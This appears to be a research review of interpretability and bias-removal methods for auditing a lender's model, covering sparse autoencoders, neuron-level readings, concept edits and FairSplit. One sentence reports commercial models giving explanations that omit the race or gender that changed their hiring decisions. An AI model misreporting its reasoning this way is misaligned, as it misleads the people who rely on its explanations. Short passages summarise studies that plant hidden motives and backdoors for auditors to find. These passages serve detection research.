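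### Training the same SAE twice

SAE training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both had about 32,000 latents and processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the seed differed.

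The latents of an SAE have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose first had to pair them up between SAEs. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder weights, and counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, each time with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold is fairly loose, since it allows two directions to be about 45 degrees apart, but chance would almost never produce a match. In the layer's 768-dimensional output, the closest of 32,000 random directions to any given direction would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.15.

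Only 42% of the latents passed. On Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, 30% did. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one.

These percentages depend a good deal on the SAE. The overlap fell as the dictionary grew and rose with longer training. It was also higher for SAEs that penalise the size of their latents than for SAEs that keep only the K largest. Earlier researchers had found more than 90% agreement on GPT-2 with smaller SAEs that use the penalty. The SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* keep the K largest, so an auditor who downloads one should expect retraining with a different seed to give a noticeably different dictionary.

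Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured stability one latent at a time. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and calculated

stability = number of other SAEs with a matching latent ÷ 95

with a match again meaning a cosine of at least 0.7, but only between decoder directions. The average was about 0.75, and few latents were close to it. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none.

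Removing unstable latents had little effect on reconstruction or on GPT-2's predictions, while removing a quarter as many stable ones did much more damage. Gerasimov and colleagues chose this ratio to make the comparison fair, because unstable latents were active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones). Many unstable latents responded to fragments of spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels and in 11% of the stable latents' labels.

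This is reassuring for an auditor who finds a stable latent for sex, but less so for one concerned about small groups. Gerasimov and colleagues measured average effects over ordinary text, and a latent that affects one applicant in a thousand would barely change the average. Such a latent is also rarely active, and rarely active latents tended to be less reproducible in both studies.

### The same space with different directions

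A latent that fails to reappear may still describe something real. Suppose a layer stores facts about an applicant's background in a three-dimensional space. One SAE might describe the space with the first set of directions below, and another with the second:

| | First SAE | Second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.67, 0.67, −0.33) |
| Latent 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67) |
| Latent 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (0.67, −0.33, 0.67) |

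The two sets span the same space, but no cosine between them is above 0.67, so none of these latents would count as a match. An auditor who erased one latent would get a different result with each SAE, but erasing the whole space would give the same result with both.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different SAEs trained on GPT-2 rarely matched one by one, but together occupied similar regions of the activation space. Each region's effective dimension was 59% to 65% of the whole layer's, so erasing one would also remove much other information. A more practical remedy is to train several SAEs, pool their latents and build a new SAE from the ones that reappear most often. After brief further training, these SAEs reconstructed the activations almost as well as ordinary ones.

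### Splitting and absorption

Changing the size of an SAE's dictionary can change an audit's result even if the model stays the same. Suppose a small SAE has one latent for women, active on 90% of women's letters and 10% of men's. In a larger SAE, this latent might split into separate ones for female nurses, female teachers and other women, each active on 30% of women's letters and 3% of men's. The largest difference between the groups on any one of these latents falls from 80 percentage points to 27. A lender whose alert triggers at 60 points would get an alert with the small SAE but not with the larger one.

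Absorption can also make ablation misleading. If a latent for female nurses activates instead of the "women" latent on some letters, ablating the "women" latent changes nothing for those applicants, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that the model ignores their sex. Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in their SAEs, but the available test was mostly used on the residual stream, and their SAEs read a different part of the network.

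They conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations, but not a complete list of the features a model "truly" uses. Whether that division helps with a particular audit is then a practical question.

### Latents against simpler tools

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes on SAE latents with ordinary probes across 113 datasets. They chose conditions in which SAEs ought to help, such as few training examples, rare classes, mislabelled data, and test texts unlike the training texts. The SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results.

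*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports a similar result. An ordinary linear probe detected harmful intent in users' requests nearly perfectly, even on new kinds of request. A probe limited to a few sparse autoencoder latents could fit the kinds it was trained on but did clearly worse on new ones.

Interpretable latents are not necessarily good for steering either. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (2025) ranked 90 SAEs from three language models by how interpretable they were and by how well they worked for steering. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was about 0.30, which means that the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also the better one for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

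An auditor who wants to know whether the lender's model represents race should therefore start with an ordinary probe. These results are much less relevant to searching for attributes nobody has thought of, which Peng and colleagues consider the better use of SAEs.

### Labels that fit only some of the evidence

Paulo and Belrose also had a language model label the latents of two SAEs and scored each label on 100 passages that activated the latent and 100 that did not. An uninformative label would score about 0.5. The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the labels scored below 0.62.

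A latent may not be reproducible even if its label scores well. The label "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations" scored 0.865, but the latent's partner in the other SAE pointed in an almost unrelated direction and responded to characters inside longer words. Gerasimov and colleagues also cite work by Heap and colleagues (2025) in which SAEs received plausible labels even when they were trained on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. An auditor can get a baseline by running the whole labelling procedure on an untrained copy of the lender's model.

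A label can also correctly describe what activates a node but miss what the node does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a node in Llama 3.1 8B that pushes the model towards the word "John" both when the subject is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the node is active does not mention "John". In the lender's model, a node labelled "hospital work" might similarly push towards "she".

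Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) have a different fault, which is that they produce details that are false in the specifics but usually right in theme. If an NLA describes an applicant as "a nurse from Lagos" and the letter mentions neither nursing nor Lagos, the description may be some evidence that the model has inferred a foreign background, but it is not good evidence that the model has inferred a Nigerian one.

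The easiest check is to rewrite the labels using texts from the setting where the model is used. Ahsan and Wallace did this and found that a latent labelled "vehicle maintenance" tracked heart valves. The lender should then score the new labels on letters not used to write them, including hard negatives such as letters from male nurses. It should also look for the feature with a second method. If a probe for sex and a latent labelled "women" give similar scores to the same unseen letters, the label is more believable, though both could still be detecting occupation. Swapping "Mr" for "Mrs" in otherwise identical letters would help to separate the effect of sex from that of occupation.

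### The case for the model's own nodes

Researchers turned to SAEs because single nodes in language models seemed to mix unrelated subjects. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, argues that they had largely misread the nodes. Cammarata helped develop the study of single nodes at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, the company that built Rakuten's SAE-based filter. If he is right, auditors could examine a language model's nodes directly, and the choice of seed and dictionary size would no longer matter.

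The essay returns to InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network that supplied the best-known examples of tangled nodes. One node responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape they share. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found another example, in which a feature for cars appeared to spread into nodes for dogs, as if the network were storing it wherever there was room. Cammarata now reports that nothing later in the network uses that combination, and he knows of no second published example.

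He attributes much of the remaining difficulty in interpreting nodes to InceptionV1's design. Almost none of the nodes in its last layer were easy to interpret. After he added later architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser nodes, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car.

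Cammarata's account is hard to reconcile with superposition as the toy models showed it. In the two-node layer, "divorced" and "moved recently" shared a node only because there were too few nodes. By Cammarata's account, a real network with too few nodes would be more likely to have a single node for something like "recent upheaval".

Cammarata's evidence on language models is more limited. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he treated each node's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started found only about 1.7% of nodes interpretable, by its most generous measure. He warns that the new figures depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job.

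The second condition matters a lot in an audit. Cammarata describes a node that began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy" and then responded to "do it yourself". Each step is reasonable, but a node could grow just as reasonably from "nurse" to "woman". A researcher might count that as one function with an offshoot, but in a lender's model the node would have gone from detecting an occupation to detecting a protected attribute.

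### The replies and the first tests

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises three sceptical replies that MIT Technology Review reported. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata accepted that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that how much combinations of nodes matter is still an open question.

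Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because a researcher may know what most nodes respond to and still understand little about how thousands of them combine to produce an answer.

Goodfire has published proper tests since Potts raised his objection, which was fair at the time. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the node activations in the experts, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write a description of each node they tested. Using only the description, a second model could tell passages that activated the node from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also estimate the node's strong activations token by token. Putting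 these estimates back into the network repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching off the node.

The repair test is the more impressive of the two because random text is easy to rule out. Suppose a node is active on 1% of the lender's letters, and its description correctly classifies 95% of the letters that activate it and 95% of those that don't. Out of 10,000 letters, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 that activate the node and wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900. Only 16% of the flagged letters would activate the node.

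Tigges and colleagues accept that some nodes have several unrelated roles. They also find that descriptions work best for strong activations. This does not resolve the concern Templeton and colleagues had about SAE latents, that subtle discrimination may show up in weak activations.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether the sparsity result holds elsewhere. The post covers 23 open models and measures how many nodes each must keep per token to limit the rise in prediction error to the same 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have so many more nodes that the number needed went up in every family:

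| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Nodes needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Nobody could read 286,000 node labels for each word of a loan letter, even if every label were perfect. The post doesn't test the labels, so it is evidence about how much work an audit would take, not about whether nodes are legible. It does suggest one reason for caution about mixture-of-experts models. In two of them, the nodes looked selective largely because the model had already grouped similar tokens before the nodes received them. inneratom-ai has not yet checked whether this happens in the model Goodfire used.

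Shone and Dunlap are closer to Cammarata's view. They found that a node added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The "John" node is consistent with this, since it is used for two unrelated subjects but adds the same word for both. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many nodes, most of them for concepts related to that fact. If race works the same way, an auditor might be able to interpret each node involved but would still have to find them all.

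The two camps may partly be describing different parts of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this kind of compression in the residual stream but not in the nodes, because it is more needed in the residual stream and having it everywhere would cause too much interference. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has more than 18,000 nodes in each layer but a residual stream of only 3,584 numbers. Many probes and SAEs read the residual stream, so they could still be needed there even if Cammarata is right about nodes.

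None of this evidence comes from tabular transformers. In one such model, TabPFN, Knauer and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of nodes were significantly selective for a concept, though they searched only for medical diagnoses. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that it is also unknown whether Goodfire's techniques work on the leading laboratories' unpublished designs.

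### Planting a feature and looking for it

Arguments about labels are hard to settle because nobody has a list of the features a real model uses. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to have a known hidden feature and asking auditors to find it. Anthropic did this with a hidden motive, and its agent found it in at most 15% of attempts, even with an NLA.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested nodes on models given extra training to plant behaviours, including backdoors, which a particular trigger sets off. Comparing each node with the same node before that training helped an auditor find what the training had added. In separate tests, nodes steered models about as well as trained methods did, and detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.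 Comparing with an earlier version would help a lender that has customised an open model, but it would not help with a feature for race that was already in the open model.

A fairer comparison of the methods would use the kind of data the lender uses. Researchers could train 20 loan models, half of them on records altered so that a combination of postcode and work history counted against one group. Each team would get either the nodes, an SAE, probes or only the outputs, and would have to identify the altered models and the combination. A team that guessed would classify 15 or more of the 20 models correctly only about 2% of the time. Some of the unaltered models should contain the same combination without using it, to catch teams that call a model altered whenever they find a proxy.

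If Cammarata is right, the team with the nodes should do at least as well as the team with the SAE. The SAE team should also repeat its search with several seeds, because a method that finds the planted combination with one seed but misses it with another is a poor basis for an audit. Even a method that succeeds in this test might still miss features that form during ordinary training, since planted features may be more concentrated and so easier to find.

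## Whether removing a feature removes the bias

Even if an auditor finds a real feature for race and labels it correctly, removing it may leave the model's decisions almost as biased as before, as Ahsan and Wallace found with real hospital notes. Researchers working on hiring, job classification and tabular data have had more success. It helps to compare all these results by how much bias is left, how much ability the model loses, and whether the improvement holds on prompts unlike those used to design the edit.

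### Bias that appears only in realistic prompts

Researchers can test whether an edit removes bias only where the unedited model is biased, and simple tests may not find the bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models real résumés from information technology workers. They changed the name and pronouns to signal the candidate's race and gender, and asked the models whether to offer an interview. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. With short prompts this seemed to work, and the gaps in interview rates were about 2 percentage points or less in the four open models they tested.

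They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and text from its careers page. In some prompts, they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps rose to as much as 12 points. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from 2 points to 11, and three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. All these gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's careers page made little difference, so those passages were probably not the cause.

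Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also asked for the top 10%. The explanations never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the candidate's apparent group changed.

Karvonen and Marks also looked for a way to predict bias from a model's latents. Models seemed to become more biased on realistic prompts if more latents related to race or gender affected their answer to a short prompt. They tested too few models to be confident of this, but if the pattern is real, predicting bias this way would be a good use of SAEs.

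### Moving everyone to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks removed most of the bias with a method called affine concept editing. It works as follows:

1. Run invented descriptions of decisions about people, such as hiring or credit decisions, through the model. At each layer, average the activations over all the tokens for each group.
2. Subtract one group's average from the other's, divide each entry by its standard deviation, and scale the result to a length of 1. This gives a direction, u.
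3. Find the midpoint, m, between the two groups' average positions along u.
4. While the model reads a résumé, move every token's activation to that midpoint, at every layer.

The last step uses the formula

h′ = h − (h·u − m) u

where h·u is the activation's position along u. Suppose u = (0.6, 0.8), m = 4 and h = (5, 2). Then h·u = 4.6, which is 0.6 too high, so the new activation is (5, 2) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.64, 1.52). Its position along u is exactly 4, as it would be for every other candidate. Race and gender each have their own direction, and the method corrects for both.

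Setting the position to the midpoint between the two groups' averages changes activations less than setting it to zero. If the averages are 4.5 and 3.5, moving every activation to zero shifts a typical one by about 4, which may put it outside the range that real text produces, while moving them all to 4 shifts it by only about 0.5. In early trials, setting the position to zero worked for Gemma-2 27B and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

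The midpoint edit reduced the gaps in all four open models to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. It also worked when résumés signalled race only indirectly, through a college affiliation. Karvonen and Marks added membership of the alumni network of Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or of Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, and editing with directions built from names reduced that gap too. A college can also signal other things, such as prestige, but an edit aimed at race probably would not remove a preference based on those.

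This is the best evidence so far that removing a feature can remove bias in a language model. But a new linear probe might still find race after the edit, which LEACE would have prevented. Because of the division by standard deviations, u may not run exactly from one group's average to the other's, so the groups can still have different averages in other directions.

### What the edits cost

Karvonen and Marks measured lost ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. They also recorded the share of candidates whom each model chose to interview:

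| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

MMLU scores fell by less than 0.5 points for two models, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. The table shows interview rates for realistic prompts. With short prompts, where the models had little bias to correct, the rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

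Karvonen and Marks attribute the larger changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that correction can't fully explain the rise of 13.5 points for Gemma-3 12B. Suppose race and gender each made a difference of 12 points, the largest gap they report. Black women would then be 12 points above the overall average, 6 for race and 6 for gender. Treating everyone as favourably as Black women would raise the average by only 12 points, so the edit must also have made the model more lenient in general. A lender whose model changed this way could approve many more bad loans, and an exam like MMLU would not reveal the change.

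A more extreme failure can still produce a perfect bias score. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, asked two small models to accept or reject invented applicants for university places and jobs. Each applicant's name suggested one of four races. For each profile, they compared four applicants who differed only in name, counting an acceptance as 1 and a rejection as 0. The bias score is the standard deviation of the four decisions, multiplied by 100 and averaged over all profiles. Accepting two of the four gives 50, and accepting or rejecting all four gives 0.

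They then searched for a "race subspace", a set of directions that together carry race. To test a candidate subspace, they patched it from one applicant into another and checked whether the decision changed as it would have if they had swapped the names. In Gemma 2B, the best subspaces gave the right decision about 85% of the time. They had 500 dimensions, roughly a quarter of the layer. Nguyen and Tan tried giving every applicant the average value within the subspace, and also tried deleting it:

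| Task | Edit to Gemma 2B | Bias score | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | None | 13.5 | 55% |
| Admissions | Average the race subspace | 5.8 | 60% |
| Admissions | Delete the race subspace | 2.6 | 63% |
| Admissions | Delete 500 random dimensions | 0 | 0% |
| Hiring | None | 8.6 | 64% |
| Hiring | Average the race subspace | 5.3 | 67% |
| Hiring | Delete the race subspace | 0 | 0% |
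| Hiring | Delete 500 random dimensions | 0 | 0% |

The scores of 0 mean that Gemma rejected every applicant. Several wordings of an instruction not to discriminate had the same effect, while a plain version raised Gemma's bias score for hiring by 137%.

Averaging was safer, but it overcorrected in admissions. Before the edit, Gemma accepted 62% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants. Afterwards, it accepted 57.5% and 63%. The bias score fell by 57%, but the remaining bias favoured Black applicants. An auditor should therefore report each group's acceptance rate as well as the size of the gap.

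### Whether an edit survives a new prompt

Karvonen and Marks built their directions from invented scenarios, so their success on real résumés shows that the directions can work on new prompts. Nguyen and Tan had mixed results when they applied a race subspace from admissions to other prompts. On hiring decisions, averaging cut Gemma's bias score from 7.3 to 2.7 and raised the acceptance rate by only 4 points. But when the admissions prompt listed the same details as bullet points instead of sentences, the edit reduced the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%.

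Averaging also seemed to work when the prompt stated the applicant's race, cutting the score from 22.3 to 4.8. But averaging the whole layer cut it to 5.1, so the subspace may have contributed little. In the other model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, the subspaces did not transfer to any of the new settings.

The two studies may disagree because they edited different amounts of the model. Karvonen and Marks changed one direction per attribute, but at every token and every layer. Nguyen and Tan changed 500 dimensions for the last token at one layer, where information about race may be mixed with information about how the prompt asks for an answer. If the model also represents race elsewhere, later layers can restore it. Limited coverage could also help explain the disappointing clinical ablations, which changed a few latents in at most five layers. Model size could also explain the disagreement between the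 two studies, since Karvonen and Marks edited models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. Nobody has yet varied size and coverage separately on the same task.

### Choosing latents by what they track or by what they do

An auditor who ablates SAE latents instead of a direction can choose the latents that correlate best with the attribute or those with the largest effect on the output. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) compared these two methods in Gemma-2-9B.

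They gave the model lists of names or jobs and told it to assign each item a race, a gender or a level of education. Assigning a race to a name tests recognition, which they wanted to preserve. Assigning a race to "janitor" tests stereotyping, which they wanted to reduce. They measured bias as the distance between the model's answers and a reference distribution. For race and gender, the reference was an equal share for every group. For education, it was US labour statistics. They then ablated the top 100 latents in each layer:

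| Bias in answers about jobs | Change with latents chosen by effect | Change with latents chosen by correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Race | −34% | +24% |
| Gender | −6% | −4% |
| Education | +76% | −31% |

For race, the latents that tracked the attribute best were the wrong ones to remove. Ablating the latents with the largest effects reduced stereotyping and lowered the accuracy of race recognition only from 94.9% to 92.9%. However, while the model's answers about engineers and developers became less stereotyped, its answers about janitors and carpenters became more so.

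For education, the same approach caused what Shan and Mueller call "prior collapse", in which the model falls back on its most common answer. Before the ablation, the model gave teachers a bachelor's degree 75% of the time and a master's 25% of the time. Afterwards, it always answered "bachelor's". For counsellors, the share with a bachelor's degree rose from 25% to 86%, and the master's degrees disappeared. The ablated latents had helped the model tell jobs apart. Ablating the latents that correlated with education instead spread the answers out, which brought them closer to the real figures. The lender could cause a similar collapse if it ablated latents that its model used to distinguish good applications from bad ones.

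The labels would have been little help in choosing which latents to ablate. Several latents with large effects in the race and gender experiments responded to dates, computer code or technical terms. Shan and Mueller think the model associates formal language with certain groups. Some of these latents may instead help the model write a tidy list. Ablating latents chosen by effect raised the output's perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text, by an average of 30%. The rise was only 3% in the best race experiment, so damaged formatting is unlikely to explain that result.

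The order of the answer also mattered. When Shan and Mueller repeated the experiment with the label before each word instead of after it, every race ablation made racial stereotyping worse. The gender edits had better results on Winogender, a set of sentences in which the model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. On the 240 sentences that contradict a stereotype, accuracy rose from 70% to 80% with latents chosen by effect and to 79% with latents chosen by correlation.

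### Letting people choose

People can also read the latents and decide which ones a model should ignore. Marks and colleagues tested this method, which they call SHIFT, on a classifier that labels people as nurses or professors based on short biographies. In its training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could score perfectly in training by detecting gender alone.

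They built one classifier on Pythia-70M and another on Gemma-2-2B, and found the latents that most influenced each classifier's answers. After reading examples that activated these latents, they judged 55 of 67 in Pythia and 43 of 46 in Gemma irrelevant to the job. They ablated those latents, then retrained the classifier's last layer on the same biased data. The test set had equal numbers of male and female nurses and professors. The "worst group" is the one of these four that the classifier got right least often.

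| Classifier | Pythia, all groups | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, all groups | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| Random latents ablated | 61.8% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 18.0% |
| Chosen latents ablated | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Chosen latents ablated, last layer retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

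After retraining, the classifiers did almost as well as ones trained on balanced data. The bias did not return even though gender still predicted every training label. This is encouraging for a lender who has only biased past decisions to learn from.

However, the biographies made the task easy, because words such as "she" and "his" revealed the person's gender. Ten of the 55 Pythia latents came from just after the embedding layer, where the model has looked up each token but not yet combined it with the others. Ablating these ten alone raised overall accuracy to 85.6% and worst-group accuracy to 72.3%. Ablating the other 45 raised worst-group accuracy to only 58.5%.

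An even simpler method, which needs no SAE, is to delete pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and then train an ordinary classifier on an early layer of Pythia. This gave 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% for the worst group. The experiment gives little reason to prefer SHIFT to deleting words, though SHIFT may still be useful on harder tasks.

Deleting words would help much less with the hospital notes, since few of them stated the patient's race. Similarly, a loan letter might mention maternity leave without using a gendered pronoun. A person reading the latents would have to decide whether a latent for maternity leave was irrelevant to the loan decision because it revealed the applicant's sex, or relevant because the leave affected her income.

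### Separating the attribute during training

A lender that trains its own tabular network can try to keep the attribute out of the decision from the start. FairSplit, the method of Shkabrii and colleagues, divides the nodes of the last hidden layer into a fair part, which the output uses, and a sensitive part, which it ignores. For each node, the method calculates

share = variation within groups ÷ (variation within outcomes + variation within groups)

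and assigns the node to the fair part if the share is above 0.5. Suppose a node's activation varies little among people who repay and little among people who default, but a lot within each racial group. If the variation is 2 within outcomes and 6 within groups, the share is 6/8 = 0.75, so the output can use the node. If the figures are reversed, the share is 0.25 and the node goes into the sensitive part. Training also penalises any statistical dependence between the fair part and the attribute, and rewards it in the sensitive part.

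The table compares FairSplit with ordinary training on two tabular datasets. The attribute is gender in Adult and a combination of gender and age in COMPAS. For COMPAS, the gap is the largest difference between any two of the four groups. Average precision measures how well the model ranks people who have the outcome above those who do not. The probes take as input whichever nodes the output uses.

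| Measure | Adult, ordinary | Adult, FairSplit | COMPAS, ordinary | COMPAS, FairSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap at the usual cut-off | 19.4 | 1.0 | 35.2 | 16.8 |
| Gap at the worst cut-off | 36.6 | 19.8 | 58.8 | 32.9 |
| Average precision | 76.7 | 72.9 | 69.1 | 66.8 |
| Linear probe accuracy | 71.7 | 60.5 | 45.1 | 25.3 |
| Small neural network probe accuracy | 79.1 | 78.5 | 48.5 | 35.2 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

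FairSplit nearly eliminated the gap on the Adult dataset at the usual cut-off of 0.5, but at the worst cut-off the gap was still almost 20 points. A lender that changes its cut-off when money is tight could bring back a gap that its auditors had found to be almost gone.

The probes show that a fair output reveals little about the hidden layer. On COMPAS, the linear probe did no better than guessing, but the small neural network still recovered some of the attribute. On Adult, the neural network recovered gender almost as well as before. The gap at the usual cut-off still fell because the output was a linear function of the fair part. When Shkabrii and colleagues gave the model a non-linear output on a set of face photographs, the gap fell only to 23.1 points, compared to 18.3 for a linear output.

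They also tested the fair part on a new task. They trained it to predict high cheekbones from features that a frozen image model had extracted from photographs, then fitted a new linear output to predict whether the person was young. The gap between men and women was 9.1 points, compared with 21.4 with ordinary training, so retraining the last layer on a related task doesn't necessarily bring back all the bias.

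How much performance a model loses from removal depends on how much the groups really differ in the outcome being predicted. In an experiment on predicting smiles, Shkabrii and colleagues changed only the difference between men's and women's rates of smiling. FairSplit lost 0.9 points of average precision when the difference was 5 points, and 6.7 when it was 45. A lender's model would therefore lose little performance if its groups default at similar rates, and much more if they do not.

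FairSplit also needs a group label for each person during training. On the face photographs, the gap was 52.8 points with ordinary training and 18.3 with FairSplit. FairSplit's gap rose to 28.0 when 30% of the group labels were missing and to 53.1 when 30% were wrong, which eliminated the benefit. A lender that guesses applicants' race from their names and addresses might do better to leave the label blank when it is unsure.

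### Erased concepts in image generators

A feature may seem to be gone because it no longer shows in the model's output. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this in image generators. They used several existing methods to edit the models so that they stopped drawing a chosen concept, such as a cat, when prompted. Then, while the edited model was drawing, they added a direction taken from the original model's activations, without changing the edited model's weights or the prompt.

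Adding the direction often made the edited model draw the concept again, whereas adding random directions rarely did. The results were clearest for objects and nudity. Most artistic styles and copyrighted characters returned only to a limited extent. Shi and colleagues caution that the added direction itself contains information about the concept, so the edited model may have built the image from that information without having kept the concept.

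This is useful evidence against relying only on output tests to show that a concept has gone. It is weaker evidence of a risk to loan applicants, because applying for a loan doesn't involve adding a direction from the old model. The practical concern for a lender is that new kinds of application, or retraining, could have a similar effect.

### When removal has worked

The table compares the experiments on the three measures. For edits that researchers tried in several forms, it gives the most successful one.

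| Experiment | Bias left | Ability lost | New prompts or tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | Under 2.5 points, from up to 12 | 0.1 to 3.7 points on MMLU | Worked on real résumés and college names |
| Nguyen and Tan, Gemma 2B | 43% to 62% of the original score | Not measured; acceptance rates rose by 2 to 5 points | Worked on hiring, failed on bullet points |
| Shan and Mueller, race | 66% of the original | 2 points of name recognition | Failed with the label placed first |
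| Marks and colleagues | Worst group within 3 points of balanced training | None after retraining | Tested only on biographies |
| Shkabrii and colleagues, tabular data | 1.0 point on Adult, 16.8 on COMPAS | 2 to 4 points of average precision | Worked on a related task with photographs |

Removal has worked best when the attribute had no proper role in the decision and the edit reached most of the places where the model represented the attribute. Both conditions held in the résumé study, where the two versions of a candidate had the same qualifications. Edits to a single layer, or to latents chosen for one wording, were less reliable. All the language models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not apply to the much larger models that a lender could use now.

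None of the language-model studies of hiring or admissions measured whether the decisions became more accurate. They had no record of which candidates did well in the job or at university, so an edit could have removed useful information without anyone noticing. Lenders can check this more easily because they know which past borrowers repaid.

A lender could settle much of the disagreement by testing several edits on one model. Its engineers would use the same invented letters to build a midpoint edit for every layer, the same edit for a single layer, and an ablation of the latents with the largest effects. They would add an edit along random directions as a control. They would then test each edited model on real letters in several formats, including pairs in which a name, a college or a former employer hints at race.

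The test would need to be large, because the gaps that remain after a good edit are small. If the two letters in a pair receive different decisions 5% of the time, measuring a gap of 1 percentage point to within half a point takes about 7,700 pairs. The engineers should also check how well each model predicts default in each group, then retrain its last layer and repeat the whole test. If the midpoint edit works when applied at every layer but not when applied at only one, coverage probably explains why earlier studies disagreed. If an edit closes the gap but makes the model worse at predicting default in both groups, it has probably removed information about risk along with race.

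## What the law asks and what an audit should record

An edit can close a gap in testing and still be unlawful, and the law may permit a feature that an auditor would like to remove. Discrimination law has two main kinds of rule. Disparate treatment rules prohibit treating people differently because of a protected attribute, including through a proxy chosen for that purpose. Disparate impact rules prohibit policies that apply to everybody but harm one group more, unless there is a good enough reason for them.

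Neither kind of rule mentions hidden features. In a disparate-treatment case about the node in the imaginary town, a court would mainly ask whether the lender was using postcode and work history as a stand-in for race. In a disparate-impact case, it would compare approval rates and consider whether the lender had a good reason for the difference. Labels and ablations are therefore most useful as evidence about treatment, and output tests as evidence about impact.

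### US credit law in December 2026

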